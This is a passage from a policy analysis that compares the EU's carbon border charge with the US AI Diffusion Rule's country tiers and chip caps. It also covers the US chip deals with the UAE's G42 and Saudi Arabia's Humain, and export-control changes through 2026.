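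The November rules make the capacity to measure emissions more important. Plants must report their emissions and carbon payments on the Commission's template, and an independent certifier must confirm any actual carbon price they claim. If an importer uses the EU's default emissions figures because the plant has no verified data, it can deduct only a default carbon price set by the Commission. A country that cannot measure emissions therefore has less to gain from pricing them.

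Fischer and Mehling would make an exception for the 44 least developed countries, which have about 14% of the world's people and produced about 1.1% of its carbon dioxide in 2019. One option they discuss is to tie the required carbon price to a country's income. If EU certificates cost €80, the EU could accept a carbon price of €20 in one of these countries as full payment, and raise that figure over time. If a country couldn't yet run a carbon price, its exporters could pay the €20 through approved carbon credits. The standard would remain open, and more countries could realistically meet it.

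Some large countries had the capacity to price carbon but did not do so in response to CBAM. Russia, a big exporter of steel and fertiliser, challenged CBAM at the WTO and has no national carbon price. The war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions had already made access to the EU market less valuable to Russia. The United States sought easier terms instead of pricing carbon, and its steelmakers rely less on the EU market than on their home market. South Africa objected to CBAM even though it had taxed carbon since 2019, so opposition to the charge does not reliably indicate opposition to carbon pricing.

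### An open standard or a large market?

No study has separated the effect of CBAM's openness from that of the EU's size, because every country outside the EU's carbon market faces the same rule. Bahí and colleagues compare countries that trade more with the EU to those that trade less, so they estimate the effect of exposure to a rule that is already open. To isolate the effect of openness, they would need a second large market that charges for carbon but doesn't deduct carbon prices paid abroad.

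In the earlier example of a mill emitting 2 tonnes, the carbon cost of an exported tonne in 2026 is €48 whether or not the mill's government charges €20 for each tonne of carbon, because the EU deducts the domestic charge. Without the deduction, a mill facing that charge would pay €40 at home and another €48 at the border, or €88 in total. The border charge would still reward cleaner mills, but it would make a domestic carbon price harder to defend. The open deduction therefore probably explains why governments responded with carbon pricing rather than with subsidies or pollution standards, which earn no deduction.

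Market size determines how strong the incentive is. If Iceland introduced a border charge with the same deduction, few governments would respond. In the Potsdam model, extending CBAM to more industries makes joining worthwhile for more countries, including the United States, even though the condition for relief stays the same. The size of the EU market therefore explains most of the difference between exposed and unexposed countries, while the deduction helps explain what the exposed countries did.

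The clarity of the published standard deserves less credit for the spread of carbon pricing. Governments knew from the 2023 regulation, and from the earlier proposal, that a carbon price would count against the charge, but the EU published the detailed rules only on 16 November 2026, more than ten months after the charges began. Türkiye, India and Brazil all passed their laws before they could know how the EU would treat free permits or carbon credits. Some may have chosen weak systems because they hoped for generous rules.

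CBAM's open rules made the clearest difference to countries the EU would not have chosen to favour. The planned US–EU steel arrangement was meant to keep Chinese steelmakers out, but under CBAM they can claim a deduction for carbon prices paid at home, as British steelmakers can until the UK link takes effect. Their deduction will grow if China makes its plants buy more of their emissions permits.

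## How did the AI Diffusion Rule sort countries, and could a country move up?

Nationality mattered far more under the Diffusion Rule than it does under CBAM. Two companies that guarded their chips equally well could face very different limits because they came from different countries. A government could get a higher limit by reaching an agreement with the United States, but BIS published no way for a country to qualify for the top tier.

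### A worldwide licence requirement and three tiers

Before 2025, the US required licences to export advanced chips to China and other countries it was concerned about, and to companies from arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. Sales to Poland or Portugal generally needed no licence. In January 2025, BIS extended the requirement worldwide and then relaxed it by tier.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Those in Europe were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The rest were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in the top tier could buy any number of chips without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies based elsewhere, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced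 models. This exception depended on both the owner's home country and the chips' location, so a Polish company's data centre in Germany could not use it.

The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them.

All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts about 120 capped countries, while *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by TecEx, a company that handles technology imports, counts around 150.

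The same list of 18 countries applied to exports of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. BIS required a licence for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and it presumed denial for companies based outside those countries.

### How buyers in the middle tier could get chips

The rule sets most of its limits in TPP. The table converts each limit into a number of chips by dividing it by the TPP of one H100 (about 15,800) or one B200 (about 36,000). Perkins Coie's law firm memo *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same H100 figures for the two country caps.

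| Route | Limit | H100s | B200s | Counts towards the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | 750 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country through 2027 | 50,000 | 22,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences after an agreement with Washington | Up to 1,580 million TPP per country | 100,000 | 44,000 | Yes |
| National validated end user | 5,064 million TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 | 141,000 | No |
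| Universal validated end user | 7% of the company's own computing power per country | Varies | Varies | No |

Small orders needed no licence. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips, but the rule's limit applied to a buyer's total from all sellers in a calendar year. Subsidiaries shared their parent company's allowance, and the chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor.

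The White House expected most orders to be this small, especially those from universities and medical institutions, and called the new process an improvement. It was one for buyers in countries where licences had been required since 2023, but a university in Warsaw, which had not needed a licence, now had to certify how many chips it had received.

Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and deny applications after that. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve quota for sales it only hoped to make.

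Every country in the middle tier had the same cap, whatever its population. The cap allowed India one H100 for every 29,000 people and Estonia one for every 27 people.

A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a national validated end user. Its quota would start at 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rise to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Several companies could qualify in the same country, so three of them could together have held 960,000 H100s by 2027, on top of the 50,000 under the cap. The cap therefore limited companies without BIS approval much more than the country as a whole. BIS intended this, and expected the caps to encourage companies to seek approval.

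A separate exception let private manufacturers import chips without using up the country's cap, so that the rule would not disrupt supply chains. It covered chips they were developing, producing or storing, but not chips they used to train AI models.

### Universal status for companies from listed countries

Universal validated end users needed only one approval to build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. Only companies from the United States and the 18 listed countries could apply for this status, so a Polish company was ineligible however secure its data centres were.

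BIS also required these companies to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in listed countries and no more than 7% in any single country outside the list. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States.

Suppose an American company has computing power equal to 1 million H100s. It must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It can place up to 250,000 outside the listed countries, but no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one unlisted country, so it would need at least four such countries to reach 250,000. The White House expected the 7% limit to allow hundreds of thousands of chips per country, which implies a company with several million chips.

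National status could therefore allow more chips in one place than universal status. The American company could also apply for national status, but it would have to apply separately for each country. Universal applicants also had better terms. BIS said it would, "as appropriate", decide complete applications within 30 days, and the rule prevented it from adding conditions beyond the published guidelines. For national status, BIS set no deadline and could add requirements based on the location's risks.

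### No published way into the top tier

BIS chose the 18 countries using two criteria, measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" that would use AI in the common interest. These criteria appear only in the preamble, the explanation BIS published with the rule. The regulation itself just lists the countries, as shown by the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). It sets no minimum standard for joining the list, names no office where a government could apply, and gives no timetable for review. BIS could add a country by amending the regulation, but it did not have to consider requests.

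The preamble also gives two versions of the second criterion. In the discussion of chips, the ecosystem should serve security and foreign policy goals that the United States shares with its allies, while in the discussion of model weights, it should encourage uses with significant economic benefits. A government might sign a defence agreement to meet the first version and fund AI start-ups to meet the other, without knowing whether either would be enough.

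Others tried to infer the standard from the list. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the 18 countries as allies that had explicitly aligned with Washington's China policies, particularly on export controls. Formal alliances explain the list less well, since Ireland, which is not in NATO, was on it, while 19 NATO members, including Poland, were not.

BIS already had a longer list of trusted countries, known as Country Group A:5, for which it relaxes controls on other sensitive goods. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland are on it. BIS does not explain in the preamble why it needed a shorter list for AI chips.

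Davis argues that states keep accession rules vague so that they can favour their security partners. The rule's criteria were vague, but its choice of countries fits the argument less well. Poland is by most measures a closer security partner of the United States than Ireland is, yet Ireland was in the top tier and Poland was not. BIS may have had good reasons, such as confidential assessments of diversion risk, but a government that cannot see its assessment cannot tell what it would have to change to move up.

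### What an agreement with Washington had to contain

However, a country could double its cap while staying in the middle tier if its government gave security assurances. Once US officials judged the assurances appropriate, BIS would add the country to a separate list of countries with higher caps.

The rule says only that a government had to commit to protecting advanced chips in line with US security interests. It does not require data centre inspections, re-export controls or limits on Chinese investment, which a government might have guessed Washington wanted, and it does not say that all three would be enough. The White House described the agreements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States, but the rule's own account of the assurances does not mention clean energy. *US Commerce Department confirms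 harsh new AI export rules*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the rule never required investment in the United States, which sets it apart from later deals.

Governments had no application form either. The State and Commerce Departments could open talks themselves, or a company that wanted a licence above the cap could say so in its application and give BIS the contact details of suitable officials in the foreign government.

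### Which standards a company could meet without its government

The company standard was far more specific. The guidelines for validated end users, which run to 19 numbered paragraphs, include requirements that a data centre operator could pass to its engineers:

- The data centre must meet the security controls associated with FedRAMP High, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year.
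- The rooms that hold the servers must have no windows. Guards must patrol around the clock, or an intrusion detection system must bring a response within 15 minutes.
- The company must no longer depend on advanced chips or certain network equipment from companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.
- It must vet staff, keep records for five years and report its chips to BIS twice a year.

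Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would check that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and nearby secure servers. A signal that takes too long to return suggests that the chip has moved.

Other requirements left BIS more room for judgement. The company needed a credible plan for respecting human rights, or a record of doing so, and officials would consider "counterintelligence concerns" about its managers and owners. A validated company still needed further permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle-tier country.

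A company could meet nearly all of these standards without its government's help. It is less clear whether the company could obtain national status that way, because the rule contradicts itself. The section on applications says that assurances from the host country's government "may be sought" before approval, but the guidelines say that a company from a middle-tier country is eligible for national status only if its government has an arrangement with the United States.

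The value of an agreement depends on which reading is right. Suppose two companies in a middle-tier country meet the published security standards. If they could qualify without their government, an agreement would bring the country at most 50,000 more H100s, from the higher cap. If their government had to sign first, an agreement would also give each company access to a quota of 320,000, for a total gain of up to 690,000. The second reading gives the government a much stronger reason to sign, since the gain is nearly fourteen times as large, but it also means that a company could spend heavily on security and get no quota if its government refused.

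An approved company could still lose access to chips for political reasons. If either government cancelled the arrangement, BIS could revoke the company's national status, even if its data centre met the published security standard.

### Why BIS wanted tiers

BIS argued that chips and models could reach hostile governments through third countries. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also argued that advanced AI could help an adversary develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or monitor its own population, and that the newest models posed the greatest danger.

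The quotas were supposed to slow the spread of the most advanced AI without stopping it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the company quotas about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. The delay would give officials time to understand each generation's risks before large clusters spread further. In BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

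The country cap still allowed large training runs. A country that put all 50,000 H100s in a single cluster and ran them at 40% of peak speed (an assumed but plausible rate) could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS said the cap would let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier, but it was assuming that the frontier would keep advancing.

Supporters also saw the rule as a way to draw customers away from China. In *With Its Latest Rule*, Winter-Levy saw validated status as an incentive for foreign companies to adopt American standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that the programme would keep American and allied companies as the preferred builders of data centres and give companies in middle-tier countries a reason to leave the Chinese technology ecosystem.

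This defence is strongest for companies. An operator choosing between Huawei and American network equipment could see that choosing Huawei would mean losing a quota of up to 320,000 chips. A ministry considering tighter export controls had no comparable figure, because nobody had said how tight the controls had to be.

### What the capped countries and chip companies objected to

The list included ten EU member states, among them Germany and Spain, but left the other 17, including Poland, Austria and Portugal, out of the top tier. On the day BIS announced the rule, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on some member states and their companies. They said the EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits because it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

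The complaint was partly practical, because the EU is a single market without customs checks between its members, and nobody at the German border would have stopped a lorry of servers bound for Poland. BIS would have had to rely on the buyer's certification that it would not transfer the chips. The caps would also have pushed companies to build in Germany instead of Poland for reasons unrelated to the security of either site.

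*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that middle-tier countries would turn to open-source AI. China could then lead an alternative set of AI technologies, helped by companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. CSIS argued that even if most data centres were in the top tier, other countries stood to lose, including India, Indonesia, Singapore, the Gulf states and Malaysia, which had been on track to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026. The Diplomat went further and expected the rule to fail and possibly produce the opposite of what Washington intended.

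The open-source argument is incomplete because a country that adopts a Chinese model still needs chips to run it, and in January 2025 Chinese companies had few to export. The rule also did not limit published models or the use of American models over the internet. The risk would have been more serious towards 2027, when more countries might have reached their caps and Chinese manufacturers might have had more chips to sell.

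Nvidia called the rule "misguided". TecEx reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that officials would find the caps almost impossible to track. BIS planned to count the chips in the licences it issued, but it would have needed separate counts for small orders, national quotas and the worldwide holdings of universal users. None of these counts would have included smuggled chips.

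Microsoft made a narrower objection in February 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical caps on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in selling more cloud services abroad, but its proposal would have kept the published part of the entry rule and removed the part that depended on a customer's nationality.

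The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, supported the rule's main aims in April 2025 but acknowledged substantial concern among foreign partners. CNAS (2025) warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling, and asked officials not to write rules they lacked the capacity to enforce.

### What governments did between January and May 2025

No government got its cap raised. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which reprints the two country lists as of 28 July 2025, shows the list for higher caps empty and the top tier unchanged.

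Several governments tried other approaches. The European Commission lobbied against the restrictions. In February, India and the United States agreed to draw up a plan by the end of the year for building American AI infrastructure in India. In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that Malaysia would tighten its rules. Malaysia's response came closest to what the Diffusion Rule was meant to encourage, but Washington was already pressing Malaysia directly about diversion to China, so the minister's promise cannot be credited to the caps.

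The public consultation had drawn only 67 comments by the time it closed in mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), though governments can also complain through their embassies.

The lack of agreements is weak evidence of whether the rule's incentives would have worked. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, and BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. Until then, buyers in countries that had needed no licence before the rule could keep importing chips without one, so they had more reason to order early than to press their governments to negotiate.

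The cap would have constrained few countries in its first months anyway. It covered three years of purchases, so a country whose companies expected to buy 10,000 H100s a year would never have reached it. Reaching an agreement could also have taken much longer than four months. The EU and the United Kingdom started with far more in common and still needed well over a year to negotiate the link between their carbon markets.

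Governments also had to guess whether the rule would last. President Biden's officials issued it a week before President Trump took office, and the new administration had not committed to keeping it. Suppose higher access was worth 100 to a country if the rule survived, the burden of an agreement was 30 on the same scale, and signing raised the chance of getting that access by 90 percentage points. The expected benefit of signing would be 90 if the rule was certain to survive, but only 27 if the government gave it a 30% chance. Signing would be worthwhile only if the government put the chance above one in three, and even then it might prefer to wait a few months to see whether the rule survived.

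## What did the Gulf states give in exchange for AI chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) started making concessions for AI chips in 2023, more than a year before the Diffusion Rule. Its leading AI company, G42, cut ties with Chinese firms, and the UAE government later promised to finance data centres in the United States. By July 2026, approved companies in the UAE could buy advanced chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia also pledged large investments, but its companies still need licences.

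Negotiating with G42 is close to negotiating with the UAE government. Its owners include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the US private equity firm Silver Lake, according to InnovationAus' *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

| Stage | What Washington wanted | What the UAE side did or promised | What it received | Time taken |
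|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Distance from China, US security standards | G42 cut ties with Chinese firms and agreed safeguards with Microsoft | $1.5 billion from Microsoft, some chip licences | 5 months from the break to the Microsoft deal |
| May 2025 | Investment, protection against diversion | US data centres to match those in the UAE | A framework agreement, with a reported 500,000 chips a year | About 2 months after the UAE's main investment pledge |
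| September–October 2025 | Tighter safeguards, a specific investment | An undisclosed sum | Licences for US companies in the UAE | 4–5 months after the framework |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting | G42's compliance system | Approval for G42 to buy up to 35,000 chips | 6 months after the framework |
| July 2026 | G42 to become a US company by April 2027 | G42 is reportedly considering a share sale to US investors | Licence-free access for approved companies | 14 months after the framework |

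### The break with China

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to countries on several existing lists. One was a missile technology list that included the UAE until July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The UAE therefore needed licences because of a list unrelated to AI, and BIS published no AI-related condition for removing the UAE from it.

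G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms the following month, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also removed its Huawei equipment. The licence requirement was only part of the pressure on G42, since US lawmakers had been questioning its dealings with China.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a contract with each other, called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They drafted it with the US and UAE governments and consulted Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are. The agreement also gave US officials an American company to hold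 responsible if G42 broke its promises.

Under the Biden administration, Microsoft got licences that let it build computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. G42 also got some licences.

### The May 2025 agreement

President Trump announced an AI agreement with the UAE on a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance US data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. This commitment supports a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment framework agreed in March. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to US ones, with strong protections against diversion.

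In return, the United States agreed to support a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Verdict reports that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers and reserve the computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved providers.

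Neither the US nor the UAE announced how many chips the UAE could buy. Sources told Reuters that a draft would allow it 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 of them for G42 (Malay Mail, 2025). An earlier US plan had allowed about 100,000 a year for the whole country, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

InnovationAus reports that the draft left the security requirements, and even the definition of an advanced chip, to a later working group. So the negotiators seem to have agreed on a quantity before the safeguards.

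### Licences for American companies first

Microsoft received the Trump administration's first chip licences for the UAE in September 2025. They covered Nvidia GB300s equivalent to 60,400 more of the much older A100s, and came with what Microsoft calls "updated and stringent" safeguards. In October, BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of exports after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount", according to TechInformed, which cites Bloomberg. These licences went to American companies such as Oracle and excluded G42.

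By then G42 had elaborate security measures, at least by its own account. Semafor describes data centres built only with Western hardware, and computing equipment kept separate from the cooling systems and cameras so that attackers could not use those systems to reach it. G42 screened customers, staff and visitors, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work there. It also monitored computing loads for signs that a customer was training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

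Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives made repeated trips to Washington that year, but G42 had few security improvements left to offer. The delay therefore suggests that good security was not enough to get a licence. However, Rachel Ziemba, a political risk analyst, thought the delay might have happened because the administration had too few people to process the applications.

On 19 November, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or their equivalent, each to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS was still discussing the requirements with both companies.

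G42's approval was considerably larger than Microsoft's. Microsoft's covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, while G42's covered 35,000 GB300s, which equal at least 250,000 A100s. An A100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,000, and a GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The combined TPP of G42's chips is therefore at least 1,260 million, well above the Diffusion Rule's default cap of 790 million for the whole country. The approval was still only about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had reportedly been promised.

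### Licence-free access and a deadline

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, its longer list of trusted countries. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country on the list outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier countries coordinate their rules.

Although the UAE was in the group, BIS dropped the chip licence requirement there only for government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. Other Emirati companies still needed a licence, unlike Polish companies in Poland. BIS also said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm.

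The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again to keep it. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether G42 would have to move its headquarters, change its owners or simply register in the United States. Days after the rule came out, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors.

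BIS said it gave the UAE better treatment because of the country's export controls, its trade and investment ties with the United States, and decades of cooperation against Iran. It also cited the UAE's "key role" in the US-Israeli military operation against Iran that began in February 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the new access as a reward for that help.

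Data center construction in the UAE has lagged behind permission to import chips. In late October 2026, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, were still expected to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Assuming each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips, a fifth of what the UAE was reportedly allowed to import each year.

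### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia started later. Its crown prince launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, in May 2025, the same week the White House announced that Saudi Arabia had committed to invest $600 billion in the United States (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). In November the two governments signed further agreements, and the Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain the next day.

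Humain, then six months old, received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. G42 had cut its ties with Chinese firms two years earlier and had spent much of the time since then building secure data centres. If officials had based the quantity mainly on security records, G42 should have received more. But the conditions attached to the two approvals may differ, and the UAE was also receiving chips through American companies.

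The July 2026 rule did treat the two countries differently. Saudi Arabia did not join the trusted group, so Humain still needs licences. That October, Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, 50 of them for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Like the Emirati campus, Humain's new capacity will serve American customers as well as local ones.

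### Which terms can outsiders see?

The public knows more about the UAE's terms than about Saudi Arabia's. Even for the UAE, the investment promises are mostly public as headline figures, and information about many of the security conditions comes from press reports or G42's own statements.

| Term for the UAE | Public | Known only from reporting | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | | | |
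| Customers | Both governments will tighten checks | G42 screens all its customers | Which customers G42 must refuse |
| Chinese suppliers and staff | Nothing specific | Only Western hardware, no Chinese nationals on site | Whether the licences require this |
| Monitoring | G42 plans to verify where chips are and track their use | G42 already watches for unusual computing loads | What G42 must report, and how often |
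| US operators | US companies will run data centres | They would get about four-fifths of the chips | Whether that share is binding |
| **Investment** | | | |
| US data centres | At least as large as those in the UAE | A similar US facility for each one G42 builds in the UAE | Deadlines and penalties |
| Other investment | $1.4 trillion over ten years | A specific commitment before the October 2025 licences | The amount |

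### Disagreement over the security terms

Supporters of the deals argued that American companies would keep control of most of the chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said US cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of those in the UAE. The administration also wanted other countries to build on American technology, and the Gulf could supply money and electricity for this. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, expected Gulf capital and energy to speed up the global expansion of AI infrastructure, but also discussed the security risks.

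Some US officials told Bloomberg that the May agreement's security conditions were not detailed enough, and that the United States had got too little in return, particularly on matters related to China, for raising the planned number of chips fivefold.

A Chinese company could also use the chips without smuggling them, by renting computing power over the internet. Critics of the July 2026 rule raised this possibility, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). Guards and location checks don't prevent this, because the chips never leave Abu Dhabi. Preventing it depends on identifying the real customer behind an order and noticing what that customer does.

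G42 has announced a system meant to reduce both risks. It would verify where chips are and use cryptography to track how much computing each cluster does and for what purpose. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the approach could be "unprecedented". If the system works and US officials can inspect its records, it would address much of the criticism. But G42 described these measures as plans, and the July rule does not make access conditional on them.

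Licence-free access also takes away the chance for officials who doubt G42 to object to a licence application. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule does not allow for such debates within the administration. Exporters must still follow the separate rules against prohibited users and uses.

Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the family ties behind the deal, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX also used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. These transactions do not prove that anyone bought better treatment, but other governments cannot rule it out while so many of the terms remain secret. Some may conclude that doing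 private business with the president's family is more likely to win better treatment than building a secure data centre.

### What the investment pledges cost

The UAE's pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output. The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In July 2026 BIS valued it at over $1 trillion. Three years of new projects could hardly account for the difference, so BIS's figure probably includes shareholdings or money the UAE has promised but not yet spent.

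A pledge to invest costs much less than its headline figure because the investor keeps the asset. If the UAE puts $10 billion into a US data centre that earns 6% a year instead of a project that earns 7%, the pledge costs it $100 million a year. If the data centre is the better investment, the pledge costs nothing, but the UAE would probably have invested in it anyway.

The same promise costs more for a country that has to borrow. If it pays 9% interest on the $10 billion and earns 6% by investing it, it loses $300 million a year, three times as much as the UAE in the first example. An entry rule that rewards investment therefore favours countries with spare capital, even if their chips are no safer from diversion.

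### Why discretion worked on the UAE

The UAE case is good evidence that a government can win concessions without publishing a standard. G42 broke with its Chinese partners 14 months before BIS published security requirements for validated end users. The US could credibly threaten refusal because G42 needed licences, and the UAE had reason to expect a reward because of its close ties with Washington. Sheikh Tahnoon could also ask US officials what they wanted.

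Negotiation let the US government ask for things that an open standard is unlikely to require. An open standard could require secure buildings and customer checks in every country, but it could hardly require every successful applicant to become an American company.

Demands on an applicant can grow after it has made changes it cannot easily reverse. Suppose access is worth 100 to G42 and is certain to follow once it has met every demand. G42 spends 30 on replacing its Chinese equipment, and Washington then asks for concessions costing another 80. The total of 110 is more than access is worth, so G42 would have refused had it known at the start. But once it has spent the 30, it accepts, because it can still gain 100 for 80. A company that expects such demands may never make the first concession.

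G42 did better than this, since each new round of demands came with better access. But it now has to change its nationality to be sure of keeping that access, and other companies considering the same path will notice.

### Could another country follow the same path?

Other countries could copy most of the security measures. G42 bases its controls partly on published US government cybersecurity standards and calls its plans a "replicable blueprint" for members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent. A US draft rule of March 2026 would have applied similar terms to other countries.

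The rest would be harder for other countries to copy. A country that wanted a 100-megawatt data centre on the UAE's terms would also have to finance 100 megawatts in the United States. At an illustrative $40 million per megawatt, including chips, the US investment would add $4 billion to the $4 billion cost of the data centre at home. Few governments have that much to invest abroad, or the spare electricity for a campus like Abu Dhabi's. A country far from Iran could not have offered the military help that BIS cited in July 2026.

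Other governments also cannot tell which concessions mattered. The UAE distanced itself from China, improved security, promised investment and helped in a war, all before it got licence-free access. Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that a country did not need a long security record to get a first large approval, but two countries are too few to separate the effects of money, security and friendship. A government might therefore spend heavily on secure data centres and then find that Washington wanted investment instead.

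BIS has since published a procedure, but only for companies operating in the UAE. Any of them can apply to join the list of approved recipients, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS publishes no criteria for deciding which companies can receive chips. The same list also gives some companies easier access to military and other sensitive goods, and for those companies BIS says it will consider US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record.

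## What has decided access to AI chips since May 2025, and has cooperation been rewarded?

Outside the Gulf, access to AI chips since May 2025 has depended mostly on where a company has its headquarters and on how likely US officials think the chips are to reach China. Government cooperation has mattered less. Singapore helped US agents inspect a company they suspected of diverting chips, and signed a US-led declaration on technology supply chains. In November 2026 BIS still named Singapore one of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

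US policy also changed direction several times, so governments that wanted to cooperate had to guess what Washington would reward.

| Date | Measure | What access depended on |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Older rules on destinations and Chinese-owned buyers |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some chip sales to China | The chip's power and conditions on each sale |
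| March 2026 | Draft rule, withdrawn within weeks | Order size, plus US investment for the largest orders |
| July 2026 | Licence-free access for named companies in the UAE | A bilateral deal |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries and for data centres serving Chinese companies | Diversion risk, US headquarters and who rents the chips |

### What stayed in force after May 2025

When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the older licence requirements remained. In May 2026 BIS confirmed in guidance that they still applied to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The note warns that the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed.

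The older controls had a large gap. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but its parent could rent the same chips over the internet from a Malaysian company, which could buy them without one. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

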